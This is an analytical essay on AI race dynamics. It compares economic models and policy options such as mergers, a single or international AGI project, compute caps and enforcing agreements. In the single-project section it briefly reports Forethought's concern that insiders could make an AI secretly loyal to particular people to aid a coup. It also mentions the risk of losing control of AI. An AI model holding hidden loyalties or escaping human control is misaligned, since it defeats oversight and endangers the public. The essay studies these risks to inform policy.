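Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. In their model this can help because a joint project reduces the number of teams and may also reduce the enmity between them. They think splitting teams would be useful only in very specific situations. When capability matters much more than corner-cutting, five teams can be safer than two, but only if each team knows just its own capability. People who used to work together know a lot about one another, so a regulator who split a developer would need some way to make the new teams forget what they knew.

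Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Dziuda suggests then supporting the remaining firms so that they can afford both safety and speed. In the simplified race described earlier, going from three firms to two cuts the risk from 50 to 20 percent, and then raising each remaining firm's budget from $100 million to $120 million cuts it to 4 percent. In the full model, extra resources make a crowded industry more dangerous, so consolidation needs to come before the support. Subsidies might also attract new firms, so a government would have to control entry for as long as the subsidies lasted.

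### A single project

A government could go further and combine all the leading developers. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), this would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project could still race one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Separate companies also have reasons to compete on safety and to look for faults in each other's systems.

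The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. If the West pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead, which would let it pause at the most dangerous point. China might respond by pooling its own resources and trying harder to steal the project's models. If politicians had promoted the project as a way to beat China, it might also be hard to stop while it was ahead. In Polborn's model, small pushes are most tempting when there are two equal racers, which is what would result if each side merged its developers and the two ended up level.

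Putting governments in charge could also make the racers more eager to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. Polborn's formula also gives a double-digit risk for two racers with α = 3 who value winning as much as they fear catastrophe (π = 1). They would run a 33 percent risk, five times as high as with π = 0.1. A merger that replaced several cautious companies with one frightened government could easily do more harm than good.

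Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have no competitive reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Insiders could also more easily make the AI secretly loyal to particular people, which could help in staging a coup. Rules could require the project to share access and accept oversight, but a project with enormous power might be able to ignore them. Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

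Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is tentatively more favourable towards a project run jointly by several democracies. It models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that operated early communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. The founders would each hold part of the encryption key to the weights and could shut down the project's data centres.

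Members would ban training frontier models outside the project. Other countries that stopped training them would receive a share of the profits and cheap access to the project's AI, and countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. These measures are meant to create a monopoly, at least for a while, so the project could slow down without being overtaken.

Under the proposal, the project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to keep it well ahead. The proposal's author accepts that this would speed up AI, in exchange for more control over when to stop. The plan therefore relies heavily on the project being willing to stop. In the models, a lone developer is cautious because it has no rivals, but a project that has to outspend everyone outside it still has rivals.

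If the project succeeded, it might be hard to disband. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours an explicitly temporary arrangement because the first AGI project could grow into a world government. The 2026 proposal accordingly sets a deadline for a permanent settlement of five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first.

### Newcomers, bold and cautious

Polborn concludes that having a variety of developers is "not necessarily harmful from a safety perspective", but this holds only if newcomers are about as cautious as the incumbents. When two racers with π = 0.1 and α = 3 are already competing, a third lowers the risk only if its own π is below about 0.11. A third racer twice as eager as the incumbents raises the risk from 6.7 to 11.1 percent. A regulator cannot reliably measure eagerness to within a tenth, so dilution is a weak reason to welcome a particular newcomer.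 In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab raises the risk from 75 to 81 percent even if it is no bolder than the others.

A government could instead add a public developer designed to put safety before speed. This developer could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors find merit in this approach, according to UChicago Harris, which says Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

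Whether adding a public developer would help depends on what happens to the private firms' technology if the public developer wins. In the simplified race, only the winner's AI matters. Suppose a public developer joins two private firms, spends $20 million on speed, and spends enough on safety to make its own system completely safe. The risk falls from 20 to about 15 percent because the public developer sometimes wins. Each private firm, however, raises its spending on speed from $20 million to $22 million, because it is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The greater caution that the full model predicts must therefore come from features the simplified race lacks.

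In Polborn's model, adding a cautious public developer does almost nothing to reduce the risk, because the other racers' recklessness still endangers everybody. If the newcomer were half as reckless as its two rivals, it would win only about 6 percent of the time, and the risk would stay at 6.7 percent. Matching their recklessness would lower the risk to 6.1 percent, but the newcomer would then no longer be cautious.

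### Making victory worth less

Polborn and Gan agree much more closely about measures that don't change the number of developers. In Polborn's linear example with two racers, halving the decisiveness of a lead cuts the risk from 6.7 to 3.4 percent. In Gan's model with three labs, the same change lowers the risk to 49 percent, which is slightly better than removing a lab.

Helping customers switch between AI companies would make a lead less decisive, but it would do little about a lead that grew because one company's AI was speeding up that company's research.

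Reducing the prize works in much the same way. If the winner's prize in Gan's model equaled the value of the business that every lab keeps, instead of three times that value, a month's head start would gain a lab half as much, and the risk would again fall to 49 percent.

Racers can also agree to share the prize, as in the pledge that Bova and colleagues study. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if µ and the original enmity are both 1, a pledge that halved the enmity between teams would cut the risk from 50 percent to zero with two teams, but only from 90 to 80 percent with ten. Sharing therefore helps most when there are few teams. The racers would also have to trust the winner to share the prize, though the winner might by then be powerful enough to refuse.

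### Publishing what each lab learns

Gan examines a more radical change, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, so none has a reason to hurry to win the prize. Because all the labs build on the same findings, each lab's research also raises the danger at every other lab, and no lab can still attribute most of that danger to the others. In the model, labs slow down to the pace that a common rule would set, cutting the average share of their computing power devoted to capability research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent.

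Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps its head start until then, and a lab that holds some research back still has a reason to race with it. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Each lab would do best by reading the others' findings while hiding its own, so publication would probably need its own rule to enforce it.

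This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. Gan's labs share the knowledge itself, which prevents anyone from being ahead. Armstrong's teams learn only who is ahead, so a team that is slightly behind can still cut corners to overtake.

### Slowing one developer or all of them

A developer worried about the race could slow down. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, rivals should respond to a credible commitment to slow down by doing the same, which can leave everyone better off. Gan finds that restraint by one lab has a much smaller benefit than the same limit on all three labs. The table gives the risk of catastrophe in each case.

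| Limit on the share of computing power spent on research | One lab obeys | All three obey |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

The first column applies only if the lab keeps its word, even though the lab would gain by speeding up again. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would have the same weakness.

Even a common rule has to be strict to make much difference. Cutting research's share of computing power from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 to 22 months, because the supply of computing power keeps growing, so slower labs have more of it when they reach the later stages. If politicians would accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47 percent risk.

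A bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in California in December 2026 comes close to the rule in Gan's model. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*, the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to frontier AI research, starting in April 2027. It would also make them wait a set period before using a new model to automate that research. The delay could make a lead less decisive, since a company couldn't immediately use its best model to build the next one. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

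The SAFE AI Act would let the federal government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft in Congress, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Gan's racing labs complete the whole takeoff period in that time.

A common rule can fail if it exempts the wrong developer. SB 27 applies only to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. Exempting small firms partly answers critics who fear that regulation will protect incumbents. But in Polborn's model, the most eager racer determines the danger for everyone, so exempting a single bold developer could make the rule ineffective if that developer were able to keep up with the rest.

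The same problem arises with developers abroad. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responds that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. This argument is strongest while Chinese developers are behind and depend on American work. It would no longer apply if they took the lead, and nobody has shown how much of their progress comes from copying.

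### Why agreements are harder with more racers

Without a law, developers would have to enforce an agreement themselves, and a standard calculation from the theory of repeated games shows why this gets harder as their number grows. Suppose N racers could share a prize worth 1 equally in every period. Any one of them could instead break the agreement and seize the whole prize once, after which the others would never cooperate again and the cheat would earn nothing more. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar in the next period. Sharing forever is worth 1/N + δ/N + δ²/N + …, which adds up to 1/(N(1 − δ)). This is at least as good as seizing the prize if

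δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.5 with two racers, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. Each racer in a larger group gains the same amount from cheating but gives up a smaller share.

For AI developers, δ depends on the interest rate, the chance that the race will end, and how quickly they detect cheating. A racer that sees a one in four chance that the race will be over by the next period can value a dollar earned in that period at no more than 75 cents. At most four such racers could sustain an agreement. Detecting cheating sooner raises δ because it shortens the period, which is the time a cheat can profit before the others respond. If a dollar a year from now is worth 64 cents, a one-year period allows an agreement between only two racers. Shortening the period to six months raises δ to 0.8, which is enough for five.

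The risk of a shared catastrophe can make an agreement easier to keep. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and seizing it carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe ten times as bad as the prize is good. Seizing it is then worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so nobody would cheat, however many racers there were. If the risk is only 1 percent, seizing the prize is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, and the number of racers matters almost as much as it would without the risk. Agreements may therefore be least stable when the danger is real but looks small to each racer.

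Danger plays a similar role in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can pause and start again, unlike those in their earlier paper. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, more slowly than a racing firm does. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by a smaller amount, as its rival's capability grows.

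A firm loses less profit by slowing to the speed of safety if its rival slows down too, because the rival then does less damage to its profits. In one of the paper's examples, the growth rate of a firm's profits falls by 0.5 if both firms slow down and by 1 if it slows down alone. If the hazard from racing, measured on the same scale, is below 0.5, firms that start level can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing, so racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium.

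In the middle range, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With a hazard of 0.9, if the leader slows down until its rival draws level and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, though both would prefer the safer equilibrium. Reaching that equilibrium also requires the leader to let its rival catch up, which would be hard for a company whose investors are funding its lead.

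The firms can sustain a slowdown by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard is low enough to make this threat credible, the threat works exactly when each firm would earn at least as much if both pace as if both race. This condition resembles the one for sharing a prize, except that danger now makes cooperation more valuable.

Secrecy weakens the threat because AI companies can use a model internally before the public sees it. If a cautious firm advances half as fast as a racing one and new models stay hidden for a year, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead worth six months of racing before its rival finds out. In the middle range of hazard, a long enough delay in detection makes the slowdown impossible to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. With five developers,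 each would need to trust the evaluators at the other four, since a single hidden lead could restart the race.
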